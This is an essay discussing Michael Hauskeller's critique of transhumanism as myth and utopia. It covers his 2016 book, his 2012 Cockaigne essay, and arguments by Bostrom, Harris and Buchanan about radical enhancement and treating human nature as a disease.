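# Michael Hauskeller's "Mythologies of Transhumanism" (2016) and the reading of transhumanism as a story

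## Transhumanism, Hauskeller and the book

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to go far beyond their present biological limits. Its supporters hope to defeat ageing, make people more intelligent and end suffering, and many expect that we would eventually become a different kind of being, which they call a posthuman. A posthuman would be descended from humans or engineered from them, and its capacities would greatly exceed those of any present human. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner explains that a transhuman is someone on the way from the human to the posthuman.

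The World Transhumanist Association, for years the movement's main international body, defined transhumanism in its FAQ as a movement whose members believe that fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason is both possible and desirable. A transhumanist therefore has to defend both claims. In *Mythologies of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2016) challenges the second. He thinks the case for radical change looks convincing only against the background of certain stories about what humans are and what a good life for them is.

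"Enhancement" needs a definition too, since ordinary medicine also changes bodies by technical means. Blackford (2021) defines it, roughly, as increasing a capacity that no disease, injury or other impairment has reduced. Giving a blind man his sight back is therapy, while giving a man with good eyes the sight of a hawk is enhancement. The distinction is unclear in some cases, and Blackford's own example is ageing, which an engineer might well regard as one more disease. He also takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar a distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. A drug that lifted an average memory to the level of a very good one would be a moderate enhancement. Radical enhancement, the kind Hauskeller objects to, raises human capacities or lifespan far above what any human has had. A life of a thousand years would qualify.

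### The writers Hauskeller answers

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, credits Julian Huxley, an English evolutionary biologist and the first director of UNESCO, with coining it in 1957 in an essay called "Transhumanism". But the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had already used the word in a 1940 paper. Hauskeller dates Huxley's definition to 1927, which looks like a mistake.

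Huxley's essay discusses the depth and wholeness of the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development". Farman points out that it leaves out space travel and reproductive technology, which Huxley speculated about elsewhere. Huxley also writes that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe is becoming conscious of itself, and that humans are to help this process along. So transhumanism had a story about the cosmos, with humans in the leading role, before it had much to do with technology.

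The organised movement took shape in California in the 1980s. Max More, a British-born philosopher who had changed his name from O'Connor, co-founded the Extropy Institute there and later ran Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Nick Bostrom, the movement's best-known academic philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His co-founder David Pearce wants biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and leave the biological body behind. Hauskeller reports in *A Cure for Humanity* that the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thinks the first person to live for a thousand years is probably alive already. According to Ross's doctoral thesis, *Transhumanism* (2019), such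 writers recast human finitude as a series of technical problems with technical solutions.

Unlike the others, John Harris, a British bioethicist and the author of *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), writes as a moral philosopher and not as a member of a movement. He argues that we have a moral duty to enhance ourselves and our children. Hauskeller still includes him and calls his position "crypto-transhumanist", because he counts anyone who supports radical enhancement as a transhumanist, whatever label the person prefers. Susan Levin adopts the same rule in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* (2024) and cites Hauskeller for it.

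The rule is reasonable, though it makes Hauskeller's task harder. Few readers need persuading that More's manifestos ("Let us blast out of our old forms") tell a story. Harris offers premises and a conclusion, so it would be much more interesting to find that his argument also relies on an undefended picture of human life.

Transhumanists also differ in what they want. Farman reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which seeks to improve the living body, and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which looks forward to minds on computers. He also finds two accounts of history in transhumanist writing. In one, humans have always used tools and developed with them, so a cyborg is just the latest and most complicated case. In the other, superior machine intelligence breaks completely with human history and makes us obsolete. A person could believe parts of both, but only the first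 is reassuring.

Philosophers disagreed about how seriously to take transhumanism. Sorgner quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who dismissed the movement as "a handful of freaked-out intellectuals". Hauskeller later came to nearly the opposite view of its reach, writing that if transhumanism just means endorsing radical enhancement, "it seems that we are all transhumanists now". That is surely an exaggeration, but it explains why he thought the subject deserved several books.

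### Hauskeller's route to the book

Hauskeller was professor of philosophy at the University of Exeter when Palgrave Macmillan published the 225-page *Mythologies of Transhumanism* in November 2016. It was his third monograph on enhancement, after *Better Humans? Understanding the Enhancement Project* (2013) and *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* (2014). He had also written *Biotechnology and the Integrity of Life* (2007), which The Philosophical Salon's *About Michael Hauskeller* lists among more than a dozen philosophical books, and co-edited a handbook on posthumanism in film and television (2015). In January 2018 he moved to the University of Liverpool as head of its philosophy department, and he is still a professor there.

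Hauskeller says in the University of Liverpool's *Michael Hauskeller* that most people would call him an ethicist, but that working out what is permissible and impermissible "does not hold much interest for me". He thinks people who debate such questions are really arguing about who we want to be and what kind of world we want to live in. He sees philosophy as "more akin to therapy than to science". He is therefore the wrong author for readers who want a verdict on whether the law should allow a particular technology.

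Since 2017 Hauskeller has worked mostly on death and the meaning of life, which he regards as a continuation of his earlier work. He gives the example of radical life extension, whose supporters seem to think that life is meaningless as long as we have to die, while its opponents tend to think that life would be meaningless if we didn't.

### From logos to mythos

The title of the book's introduction, "From Logos to Mythos", reverses a familiar formula. The usual account is that Greek philosophy began with a move from *mythos*, story, to *logos*, reasoned argument. The poets had explained thunder by the anger of Zeus; then Thales and his successors started to look for causes in nature. Hauskeller denies that anyone has completed this move or could complete it. He writes that logos "always remains firmly rooted in mythos" and takes its direction and purpose from there. He therefore starts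 from transhumanists' arguments and works back to the stories that make those arguments seem worth giving.

Hauskeller uses "mythology" to mean the telling of stories that carry a deep cultural or spiritual significance and that explain and justify a practice, whether people already follow it, are adopting it, or only wish it existed. A myth in this sense can be true or false, but it has to answer the sort of question he borrows from the writer Steven B. Harris, such as "Who am I?", "Where am I going?" and "What will happen to me when I die?" He also draws on the British philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that the concepts in our arguments come wrapped in fantasies, hopes, fears and vanity, and that philosophers should begin by noticing this.

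Hauskeller begins with interviews from the *Guardian*'s weekend magazine, which used to ask public figures what their superpower would be. Tom Jones, Hugh Hefner and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum all chose immortality. Gordon Brown wanted magic medicine, David Cameron and Nick Clegg wanted to teleport, and Bruce Willis wanted to fly. Hauskeller says these are old dreams that now find a natural home in transhumanism. The interviews show that the wishes are common, but they cannot show that the transhumanists' arguments depend on them, just as the old dream of flying did not weaken the case for the aeroplane.

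His second example is stronger. In the summer of 2012 he visited *Superhuman*, an exhibition at the Wellcome Collection in London. The exhibits included a statuette of Icarus, spectacles, a set of teeth, running shoes, artificial limbs and pictures of comic-book heroes. In video clips, supporters of enhancement presented it as ordinary. Andy Miah recalled that ancient Greek athletes had rubbed themselves with oil against the sun, and said that not much had changed. Bennett Foddy said that almost every medical intervention of the past 150 years had extended human life. In the brochure, the curator, Emily Sargent, invited visitors to consider that "it is our very desire to improve ourselves that makes us human".

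That sentence, for Hauskeller, is the myth at the centre of the argument. It helps to set the argument out in steps:

1. People have always used devices and substances to do better than they otherwise could.
2. The desire to improve ourselves is what makes us human.
3. So someone who rebuilds the human body is doing what humans have always done.
4. So we have nothing to fear from it.

The first step is true but uninteresting. The second step uses a collection of spectacles and running shoes to defend remaking the species, and none of the exhibits supports it. Without that step, spectacles and a permanently altered body are different things, and each needs its own defence. Hauskeller has a point here, and Farman's observation about the two accounts of the past strengthens it, because transhumanists who promise a complete break with human history can hardly also argue that nothing has changed.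 But the source is a museum brochure, and Sargent put the idea forward only as a "possibility". Hauskeller would need more evidence to show that a careful philosopher argues the same way.

Hauskeller follows the theologian Neil Gillman, who holds that nobody can verify or falsify a myth of this kind, and that a critic can only testify against it or set another myth beside it. Hauskeller takes his alternative myth from Channel 4's advertisement for the London Paralympics that same summer. The 90-second film showed disabled athletes in hard training, intercut with glimpses of the accidents, wars and genetic defects behind their disabilities, and used the line "Meet the superhumans". Unlike the superhumans of comic books, who have no limits, these athletes have more limits than most of us and refuse to give in to them. Hauskeller concludes that if anything makes us more than human, it is resolve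 and courage.

Hauskeller's modest claim, that arguments for radical enhancement contain a usually undefended premise about what human life is for, is much easier to accept than his bolder one. The exhibition illustrates the modest claim well. The bolder claim is that no one can test such a premise and that only a rival story can answer it. Hauskeller offers little support for this beyond Gillman's authority, and some of his own examples count against it. Historians of medicine could check what Foddy said. Anthropologists could study whether the desire for self-improvement is universal, and students of animal behaviour could study whether it is unique to humans. Whether we ought to go on doing what we have always done would remain a question of value, but even there we can at least check whether people's answers are consistent.

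Hauskeller also says that *all* philosophies tell a story. If so, telling one is not a particular flaw of transhumanism, and his own preference for courage within limits rests on a story too.

He later gave a version of the thesis that needs no theory of myth, which Jones (2018) printed in Hauskeller's own words in *Researcher in Focus*. A change in the human condition counts as an enhancement only relative to some purpose that we assume is worth pursuing, and people disagree about which purposes are. So nobody can properly settle whether enhancement is desirable, or even permissible, before settling what gives life its meaning. Transhumanists can fairly reply that health, a good memory and more time are useful for almost any purpose, so the deeper disagreement can wait. This reply works well for modest improvements, but less well for a change so large that the person might no longer care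 about the purposes for which it was made.

### The ten chapters

Some booksellers still show an earlier plan of the book, with separate chapters on love enhancement, moral enhancement and "the bioconservative human". The published chapters have different, more playful titles, and several closely resemble Hauskeller's papers. The abstract of chapter 7 matches that of *A Cure for Humanity* almost point for point. In *How to Become a Post-Dog*, Hauskeller (2017) examines the idea that we owe it to animals to raise their intelligence, which fits chapter 6. In *Levelling the playing field*, Hauskeller (2016) asks whether the uneven distribution of natural talent is unfair, as chapter 8 presumably does. *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists* (Hauskeller, 2017) shares most of its title with chapter 10 and deals with robots that could do everything we expect of a human lover. The titles of chapters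 3 to 5 are less informative, but the publisher's summary places "stories of human nature" between utopia and the cultural mainstream, which is about where those three chapters fall.

| Chapter | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction: From Logos to Mythos | The thesis, and what "mythology" means |
| 2 | Anxious Dreams of a Better World | Transhumanism as a form of utopia |
| 3 | Birds Don't Fly | Probably stories of human nature |
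| 4 | Shitting Ducks | Probably stories of human nature |
| 5 | Stealing Fire from the Gods (and the Weak) | Probably stories of human nature; the title alludes to Prometheus |
| 6 | Fixing the Animal | Probably the enhancement of animals |
| 7 | The Disease of Being Human | The view that enhancement is a kind of therapy, and its spread through the culture |
| 8 | The Unfairness of Nature | Probably the "genetic lottery" and whether it creates a duty to enhance |
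| 9 | Gods Rather than Cyborgs | Probably the drive to exchange flesh for machine |
| 10 | Automatic Sweethearts | Probably robot lovers |

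## The 2012 argument that transhumanism is a form of utopianism

Four years before the book, Hauskeller published a shorter version of its thesis in the *Hastings Center Report*, an American bioethics journal. Hauskeller (2012) argued in *Reinventing Cockaigne* that transhumanism is a kind of utopianism, meaning thinking guided by a picture of a perfect or vastly better world. He also argued that this should lower our opinion of transhumanist arguments. The quotations below come from a version that predates peer review, so the published wording may differ in places.

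The essay uses Nell Eurich's loose definition of utopias as "man's dreams of a better world". The second chapter of Hauskeller's book, "Anxious Dreams of a Better World", seems to take its title from that phrase, and his earlier plan for the book called it "Dreams of a Better World". The publisher's summary also lists the theory of transhumanism as a form of utopia first among the book's themes. The theme therefore carried over into the book, though not necessarily every argument.

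### Cockaigne, the alchemists and Bacon's island

The Land of Cockaigne was a medieval fantasy of a country where food and drink fell from the sky, people had sex without marriage or shame, and nobody fell ill or died. A text of about 1458, which Hauskeller uses as his epigraph, describes its walls as made of sausages. The Fountain of Youth, which appears in many legends, made people young again.

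Hauskeller compares these with what transhumanists promise. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom asks you to imagine your 170th birthday. You feel stronger than ever, each day is a joy, and you listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" (Muzak is the background music played in shops and lifts). In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a fictional posthuman writes to present-day humans from a place with so much pleasure that "We sprinkle it in our tea." David Pearce goes further in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), predicting that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate all unpleasant experience. Hauskeller quotes him on a coming "naturalisation of heaven" with more beautiful sights, more moving music and better sex. Pearce hardly hides the comparison, since BLTC's web page for *The Hedonistic Imperative* is headed "Heaven on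 Earth?"

This kind of language also appeared beyond enthusiasts' websites. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce had commissioned, looked forward to "world peace" and "a golden age of prosperity".

Hauskeller overstates the likeness to Cockaigne, though, because he stops quoting the birthday passage too early. Bostrom's posthuman goes on to help people who have suffered misfortunes and works for an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. At an earlier stage of the transformation, the same person gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. Nobody in Cockaigne would do any of this. Both fantasies offer health, youth and a great deal of pleasure, but people want those things whether or not they have heard of Cockaigne.

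Hauskeller's next parallel is weaker still. The Greek poet Hesiod described a first race of humans who lived in a Golden Age without hard work, grief or a miserable old age, and who became "holy spirits" after they died. Hauskeller thinks these spirits are essentially the same as Ray Kurzweil's "spiritual machines", the computers to which we are supposed to upload our minds. But the two have little in common beyond the word "spirit", since Hesiod's people had to die first and the attraction of uploading is that it would let people avoid death.

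Hauskeller's comparison with the alchemists works better than his comparison with Cockaigne. The alchemists wanted not only to make gold but to cross the boundaries between kinds of things. They expected the Philosopher's Stone to make every such change possible, to serve as the Elixir of Life and to bring wisdom. The promise of wisdom helps the comparison because transhumanists put great weight on becoming cleverer, which Cockaigne doesn't offer. The alchemists also believed that everything naturally strives towards its own perfection. In their view, common metal strives to become gold as an acorn strives to become an oak, so an alchemist who turned lead into gold was only helping it along. Hauskeller finds the same idea in transhumanist descriptions of posthumanity as what humans were always meant to become, and he calls biotechnology the new Philosopher's Stone.

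The parallel becomes close in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627). Thomas More's *Utopia* and Tommaso Campanella's *City of the Sun* had described better societies but left the human body more or less as it was. Bacon's scientists, on the fictional island of Bensalem, aim at the "Effecting of all Things possible". They have food that makes human flesh harder and stronger, they revive bodies that seem dead, and they change the size, colour and behaviour of animals. They also experiment on animals to learn "what may be wrought upon the Body of Man". Hauskeller points out that Bacon wrote this almost four centuries before anyone could do much of it, and infers that the ambition came first and people then looked for the means.

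Later writers saw no end to the improvement. In 1795 the Marquis de Condorcet declared humans indefinitely perfectible and wondered what we might achieve if we could improve human nature itself. In England William Godwin thought we would become more and more godlike, and in Germany Johann Gottlieb Fichte expected science to take the burden out of work. Hauskeller slightly overstates Condorcet's view when he credits him with hoping for the conquest of death. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes a long passage in which Condorcet expects the human lifespan to keep growing without any fixed limit, but adds that man will surely not become immortal.

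Transhumanists often cite endless improvement to deny that they are utopians. Three years before Hauskeller's essay, Max More answered a similar charge from the philosopher Don Ihde, writing in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism* that transhumanism "is about continual improvement, not perfection or paradise" and that he had coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to "utopia". In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More recalled that he first called his principle "boundless expansion" and renamed it "perpetual progress" because some people thought the old name meant paving over the universe.

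More's answer works against the charge that he expects a finished paradise, but not against Hauskeller, who quotes H. G. Wells's remark of a century earlier that the modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic". On that view, More has only moved from one kind of utopia to another. But Hauskeller's argument relies on a very wide definition. If any dream of a better world is a utopia, then the people who campaigned against slavery were also utopians, and calling them that doesn't show whether they were right.

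Bostrom has never seemed to mind the word "utopia", and he used it again in the title of his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*.

### Promises and orders

Hauskeller thinks descriptions of posthuman life, though they look like forecasts, are usually meant to change the world. He draws on John Searle, an American philosopher who studied speech acts, the things people do by speaking. Someone who says "It is raining" is trying to fit words to the world, whereas someone who makes a promise or gives an order wants the world to change until it fits the words.

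Hauskeller argues that a transhumanist utopia is both a promise and a command. It promises that a wonderful future will certainly come, provided that you help and don't put obstacles in its way. That condition comes close to a command to support radical enhancement, and the promised reward gives you a reason to obey. John Harris makes the command explicit when he argues that we have a moral *duty* to enhance ourselves, which implies that anyone who refuses is guilty of something as well as foolish.

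Every version of the *Letter from Utopia* fits this account well, since the letter reads more as an appeal to readers than as a prediction. In the earliest, Bostrom (2005) has the posthuman describe its life so that readers may choose it, "making me real". An excerpt from *Letter from Utopia* (2007) challenges readers "To grow up." By 2020 Bostrom's posthuman was pleading "Please, help us come into existence!" and defining guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner".

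But we can't tell whether a description is true just by knowing its purpose. A doctor who says "Take these tablets and the infection will clear" is also making a conditional promise and giving an order, and we can still check whether the tablets work. Pearce's claim that the biological basis of suffering will be gone within a thousand years or so is likewise true or false, whatever he hopes to achieve by making it.

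The *Letter* also doesn't convey quite the certainty that Hauskeller finds in such writing. The posthuman introduces itself as one of our *possible* futures and says it can offer no blueprint or timetable. In the 2020 version, which is later than the one Hauskeller criticised, it even warns that fools will build fools' paradises, that many a moth has burned in pursuit of a brighter future, and that we should go easy on "paradise-engineering" until we are wiser. With so many warnings, its promise is closer to an advertisement for a research programme.

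### What the pictures do to the argument

Hauskeller objects that utopian pictures change how we weigh the arguments. He thinks they hide how little we know, make the outcome seem inevitable, and make our present lives look poor. They would be harmless enough if they only recruited supporters and raised money.

A simple calculation shows how a glowing picture can hide a risk. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a treatment has a 1 per cent chance of making you posthuman and a 99 per cent chance of ruining your life, which is worth 100 points. Call the gain from success *G*. The expected value of the treatment, which is each outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up, is

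0.01 × *G* − 0.99 × 100 = 0.01*G* − 99

If posthuman life would be worth an extra 1,000 points, the answer is −89, and you should refuse. If someone persuades you that it would be worth an extra million, the answer is +9,901, and refusing looks irrational, even though the treatment is just as dangerous. Even if the chance of success were one in a million, a gain of slightly under 100 million points would be enough to break even, and it is easy to imagine a gain of that size.

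Hauskeller finds this reasoning in Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that we should hold back from anything that might do grave harm until we know it is safe. Agar set it aside because enhancement has potential benefits "of a magnitude comparable with the nearly infinite potential penalties" that its opponents imagine. Hauskeller takes him to mean that the enhanced life will be so good that any risk is worth taking.

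Agar may instead have meant that if one side can put a nearly infinite loss into the sum, the other can put in a nearly infinite gain, so neither side wins that way. Suppose the invented example also included a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that loses a million points, taken out of the 99 per cent. The two enormous numbers would cancel, and the remaining 98 per cent chance of losing 100 points would leave a total of −98. On this reading, Agar has not justified taking every risk.

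Hauskeller's underlying worry still holds, because the sum is now very sensitive to the chance of success. Raising that chance from 1 to 1.1 per cent changes the total from −98 to about +902, and nobody can estimate the prospects of a posthuman life that precisely. Agar later changed his mind. Hauskeller notes that in *Humanity's End* (2010) Agar fully accepted the precautionary principle, without explaining why.

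Hauskeller calls it "intellectually dishonest" to make the risks look negligible in this way. The charge is unfair to Bostrom, who lists five levels of objection to posthumanity, from "It can't be done" to "We couldn't benefit", and says he will discuss only the last two. He explicitly sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and social consequences, while calling them obviously important. He also claims only that *some* posthuman lives would be very good, and accepts that others could be horrible. Max More even complains that transhumanists now write too much about risk.

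Transhumanism's air of inevitability comes from the alchemists' idea that things strive towards their own perfection. More wrote that "We must progress on to transhumanity". Gregory Stock, who wrote *Redesigning Humans*, thinks human nature is essentially Promethean, so we'll go on into posthumanity whether we like it or not. Bostrom describes becoming posthuman as "growing up". Hauskeller says that if posthumanity is simply our adulthood, we don't have to ask whether we want it.

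Yet Bostrom's *Letter* pleads for help, so he can't think the outcome is certain without it. The posthuman in the *Letter* tells readers that they can influence whether it ever exists. In his academic paper, Bostrom also rejects the argument from human nature outright. He isn't convinced that humans have a natural drive to overcome every limit, since people have often resisted inventions and persecuted inventors. Even if there were such a drive, he says, it wouldn't show whether becoming posthuman is desirable, because much in human nature is "thoroughly unrespectable".

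He uses the comparison with growing up more narrowly, to answer the worry that a posthuman would no longer be *me*. An adult differs enormously from the baby they once were, yet we don't think growing up is bad for the child. So a change is not bad merely because it is large. This argument is respectable, and it doesn't assume that humans have a built-in goal.

Bostrom isn't consistent about this, however, because his *Letter* relies on the idea that he rejects in his philosophical paper. The posthuman in the *Letter* calls itself the flower that follows the seed, and says that humans have been heading towards Utopia, without knowing it, ever since a "hairy creature" first knocked two flints together. Many more people can enjoy the letter than will read the twentieth page of the paper, so Hauskeller is right to take the letter seriously.

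The Mozart line illustrates the last effect Hauskeller describes, since nobody thought of Mozart as bad background music until Bostrom supplied something to compare him with. Hauskeller concludes that transhumanists find human life deficient because they have painted the posthuman future so brightly, rather than longing for that future because they find human life deficient. Pearce calls present-day humans "we primitives", and Bostrom's fable makes death look worse by portraying it as a dragon that devours people and has red eyes and green slime.

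This describes what happens to Mozart well, because the comparison does its damage where we were content before someone made it. It doesn't describe dementia well. People with a dying parent don't need a letter from the future to find the situation bad, and people disliked some of the things transhumanists want to abolish long before there were any transhumanists.

### Old wishes and good arguments

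Hauskeller seems open to the charge of committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false merely because of where it came from. He says that the utopian content of transhumanist arguments "diminishes the weight that we should give" to them, and much of his evidence is about how old the wishes behind them are. But vaccines also gave people part of what they had wanted from Cockaigne, a life with less illness, and that is no reason to doubt that vaccines work.

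Opponents of new technology also have their own myths. Bostrom mentions Icarus, who flew too near the sun; Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for giving fire to humans; and the golem, a clay servant whose makers, in the later stories, suffer for their blasphemy. *Frankenstein* is the modern version. He also quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who observed in 1923 that people had greeted every great invention "from fire to flying" as an insult to some god. For example, according to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, the city of Zurich outlawed anaesthesia because its rulers believed God intended pain as punishment for the first sin. If having a myth behind it weakens an argument, that applies to the Zurich authorities' argument at least as much as to the surgeons'.

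Transhumanists have drawn these parallels themselves. Seven years before Hauskeller's essay, Bostrom opened his history of transhumanism with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a king finds the plant of immortality and loses it to a snake, and went on to the Fountain of Youth, the alchemists and Bacon. Hughes (2012), a sociologist and fellow transhumanist, traced the wish for a radically better life back to the first hominids capable of abstract thought. Both consider this ancestry honourable, while Hauskeller finds it a reason for suspicion. Bostrom writes that the idea of human-like machines moved up from "the kindergarten of mythology" through science fiction to the "college of technological prediction". Hauskeller would later say that nobody has completed this move from *mythos* to *logos*.

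Hauskeller concedes that dreams of a better world have often driven progress, such as dreams of a world where nobody is poor, where people can say what they please, or where everyone counts equally. He adds that such dreams led to disaster in the twentieth century when powerful rulers tried to carry them out, whereas Plato could do little harm because he had no power. Bostrom draws the same lesson from Stalin. Bostrom could reply that the transhumanists he has in mind want each person to choose freely and to change gradually, which no dictator offered. This answers the comparison with tyranny, but not the worry that a person might freely choose something that turns out badly.

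After these concessions, Hauskeller can't claim that utopian origins discredit an argument. Some of his own remarks suggest a better reply. Arguments for radical enhancement depend on the premise that posthuman life would be good. Nobody has lived such a life, so nobody can report on it. Writers imagine it instead, and their pictures persuade us because they show us things we already want. The premise therefore has less support than it appears to. This reasoning doesn't depend on the age of the wishes, and it would hold equally well if Bostrom had invented the whole picture himself.

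Bostrom comes close to confirming it. After the 170th birthday scene, he says he hopes that imaginary cases like this one are "already enough to give plausibility" to his thesis, which makes the Mozart line part of his argument.

Bostrom also argues from what people already choose, and Hauskeller's essay is at its weakest here because it barely engages with this part of Bostrom's paper or the rest of it. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said it would be worth giving up alcohol, smoking and stress to do so. He concludes that we shouldn't put much trust in what people say they want when the question sounds idle. In another study, of hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom thinks old people are the best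 judges of whether another year is worth having, and most of them want it.

He makes a similar argument about the mind. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with little talent, which suggests that ability doesn't become less rewarding as we acquire more of it. He says it would be strange if the rewards stopped exactly at the limit of the present human range.

These are real arguments that don't depend on the myth of Cockaigne, but they are strongest where the change is smallest. A woman of 90 knows what it is like to be 90, and if she wants to be 91 in good health, that is evidence that another healthy year is worth having. The best musician alive can tell us about the top of the human range. Neither can tell us about a life of a thousand years or about emotions that no human brain can produce, and the further Bostrom goes beyond what such people know, the more he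 has to rely on a utopian picture. He compares us to children who can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. But adults can tell children that love is worth the fuss, whereas our only testimony from a posthuman is a letter that Bostrom wrote himself.

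## The 2016 book on human nature, mind uploading and robot lovers

Both a bright picture of the future and a bleak picture of the present make radical enhancement attractive. In chapter 7, "The Disease of Being Human", Hauskeller examines writers who describe ordinary, healthy people as defective and in need of repair. He makes the same case in *A Cure for Humanity*.

### The disease of being human

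Hauskeller uses the name "enhancement-therapy identity thesis" for their view that enhancing people is just an extension of curing them, or a particular kind of cure. If that is right, anyone who accepts a duty to treat the sick must also accept a duty to enhance the healthy.

The identity thesis is stronger than it may look, because it implies that healthy people are already patients. Many people think the boundary between therapy and enhancement is vague, and Hauskeller himself lists hard cases, such as vaccination or a treatment that lets a seventy-year-old woman have a baby. Others think the boundary is clear enough but unimportant, since all we need to know about a treatment is whether it does people good. Neither group has to believe that healthy people are patients.

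Hauskeller finds two main arguments for it. He calls John Harris's the moral argument, and it goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong for parents to let their child be born disabled or otherwise harmed if they could prevent it.
2. A disability is a "harmed condition". Someone in it has a strong rational preference not to be in it, and it is harmful compared with the possible alternatives, even if it is normal for our species.
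3. Once technology can give people more than the normal human capacities, having only the normal ones is a harmed condition.
4. So we have a duty to enhance ourselves and our children.

The first step relies on the philosopher Michael Tooley's 1972 principle that failing to prevent an evil is as bad as causing it if the outcome is the same. By this principle, someone who lets a child drown when a rescue would be easy and safe is as guilty as someone who drowns the child. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which measures harm against what is possible. Harris points out that we already think a person who can expect to live to fifty is badly off when others live to seventy. If gene therapy let others reach ninety, someone who could expect only seventy years would be badly off in the same way.

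In this paper, Hauskeller briefly rejects Harris's conclusion without refuting the argument for it. He doesn't accept that the mere possibility of improving on normal health creates an obligation to provide the improvement. He says so only because a reviewer asked for his own view, and for a defence he refers readers to his other work, especially the 2013 article "Human Nature from a Transhumanist Perspective".

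Harris could reply that new possibilities often create duties. Once insulin became available in the 1920s, it would have been terribly wrong for doctors to withhold it from a child with diabetes. But the child was ill before anyone had insulin, and the discovery changed what doctors owed the child. On Harris's definition, a laboratory breakthrough can make a healthy adult disabled overnight. This seems to me a change in the meaning of "disabled" more than a discovery about anyone's health. Hauskeller exaggerates too when he says that the mere possibility of super-ability "makes us all disabled". Harris's definition also requires a strong rational preference, so a man who has good eyes and no wish for a hawk's is not disabled.

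The biological argument comes from the American philosopher Allen Buchanan. He thinks evolution is more like a tinkerer making do with whatever is to hand than the master engineer people tend to imagine, whose products fit together perfectly. Living things may be finely balanced, but that balance can be fragile, like that of a house of cards. He writes that if the human organism is exceedingly fragile, "we may need to improve it if we are to survive". Hauskeller takes this to mean that we urgently need enhancement, which drops both the "if" and the "may".

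Hauskeller replies that humans have proved resilient, and that if Buchanan were right we should have died out long ago. This is a fair answer to the claim that we are fragile in general, but a weak one to the claim that we can't cope with new dangers, since every extinct species had also survived earlier dangers. Hauskeller adds that if we do die out, enhancement probably wouldn't have saved us, but he gives no reason for thinking so.

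Hauskeller could have made the better objection that being fragile isn't the same as being ill. A wine glass is fragile, but nothing is wrong with it. In a footnote he mentions the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who called the human being a "deficient being" but did not think we needed a cure, because our deficiencies had led us to develop culture. We lack fur, for example, but we can make coats. Gehlen's view answers Buchanan better than our record of survival does, although someone would still have to show that culture can deal with the dangers Buchanan has in mind.

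### Love, stupidity, wickedness and the dragon

Hauskeller then looks for the same diagnosis in writing about emotion, intelligence, morality and lifespan. His example for emotion is the work of Brian Earp and colleagues at Oxford, who had proposed that people might use drugs to escape harmful attachments. In a later paper they compared love with addiction, and Hauskeller thinks this turns love itself into a disease. But he reports that they say they want to treat only love that damages people's well-being. Someone who can't stop loving a violent partner has a problem by anyone's standards, so the comparison is weak evidence that the researchers consider love itself an illness.

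His example for intelligence is a 2012 talk by Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg said he had discovered that he was stupid, and that the clever people around him at Oxford were too. He compared humanity to monkeys prodding something lethal with a stick. Hauskeller reasonably asks whether such monkeys wouldn't botch their own enhancement as well. Sandberg could answer that a fairly stupid species has already invented writing and arithmetic, and that we could go on improving ourselves in small steps, checking each one. That would be sensible, but a fatal disease calls for more urgent treatment.

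On morality, Hauskeller discusses the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. In 2008 they warned that cognitive enhancement would make terrorists cleverer too. By 2012, in their book *Unfit for the Future*, they were more worried about ordinary people. They argue that evolution has left us caring mostly about people close to us and barely moved by large numbers of victims. They also think we feel responsible for what we do but not for what we let happen. In their view, voters like this won't accept the sacrifices needed to address climate change, so they want to improve our moral dispositions by biological means. One candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust. Hauskeller objects that people this flawed would probably misuse the treatment. Vero Labs was already selling an oxytocin spray, "Liquid Trust", with the slogan "trust is power", to men who wanted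 to attract women.

There is a further problem that Hauskeller doesn't raise. Persson and Savulescu count it as a defect that we feel less responsible for what we allow than for what we cause. But many philosophers think we really *are* less responsible for what we allow, so they reject Tooley's principle and with it the first step of Harris's argument. If their view is a symptom of a defect, they need treatment, and nobody has to answer their arguments. Describing human nature as a disease carries this danger, which supports Hauskeller's complaint better than the spray does.

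On life extension, Hauskeller cites Aubrey de Grey and Nick Bostrom among those who encourage us to see ageing as the worst disease. De Grey regards ageing as damage that doctors could repair repeatedly, as a mechanic keeps an old car on the road. Bostrom made the case with a story, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. The king organises trains to deliver them, and wise men explain that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. Engineers then build a missile and kill the dragon, and the king grieves for everyone who would have lived if the engineers had started sooner.

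The dragon stands for ageing, and the fable is effective against anyone who defends ageing just because it has always existed. But a dragon attacks from outside, and people can go on as before once it is dead. Ageing happens within the body, and a society without it would have very different families, careers and generations. Ageing could still be a disease, since cancer also happens within the body. But Bostrom made the question look much easier than it is by choosing a dragon.

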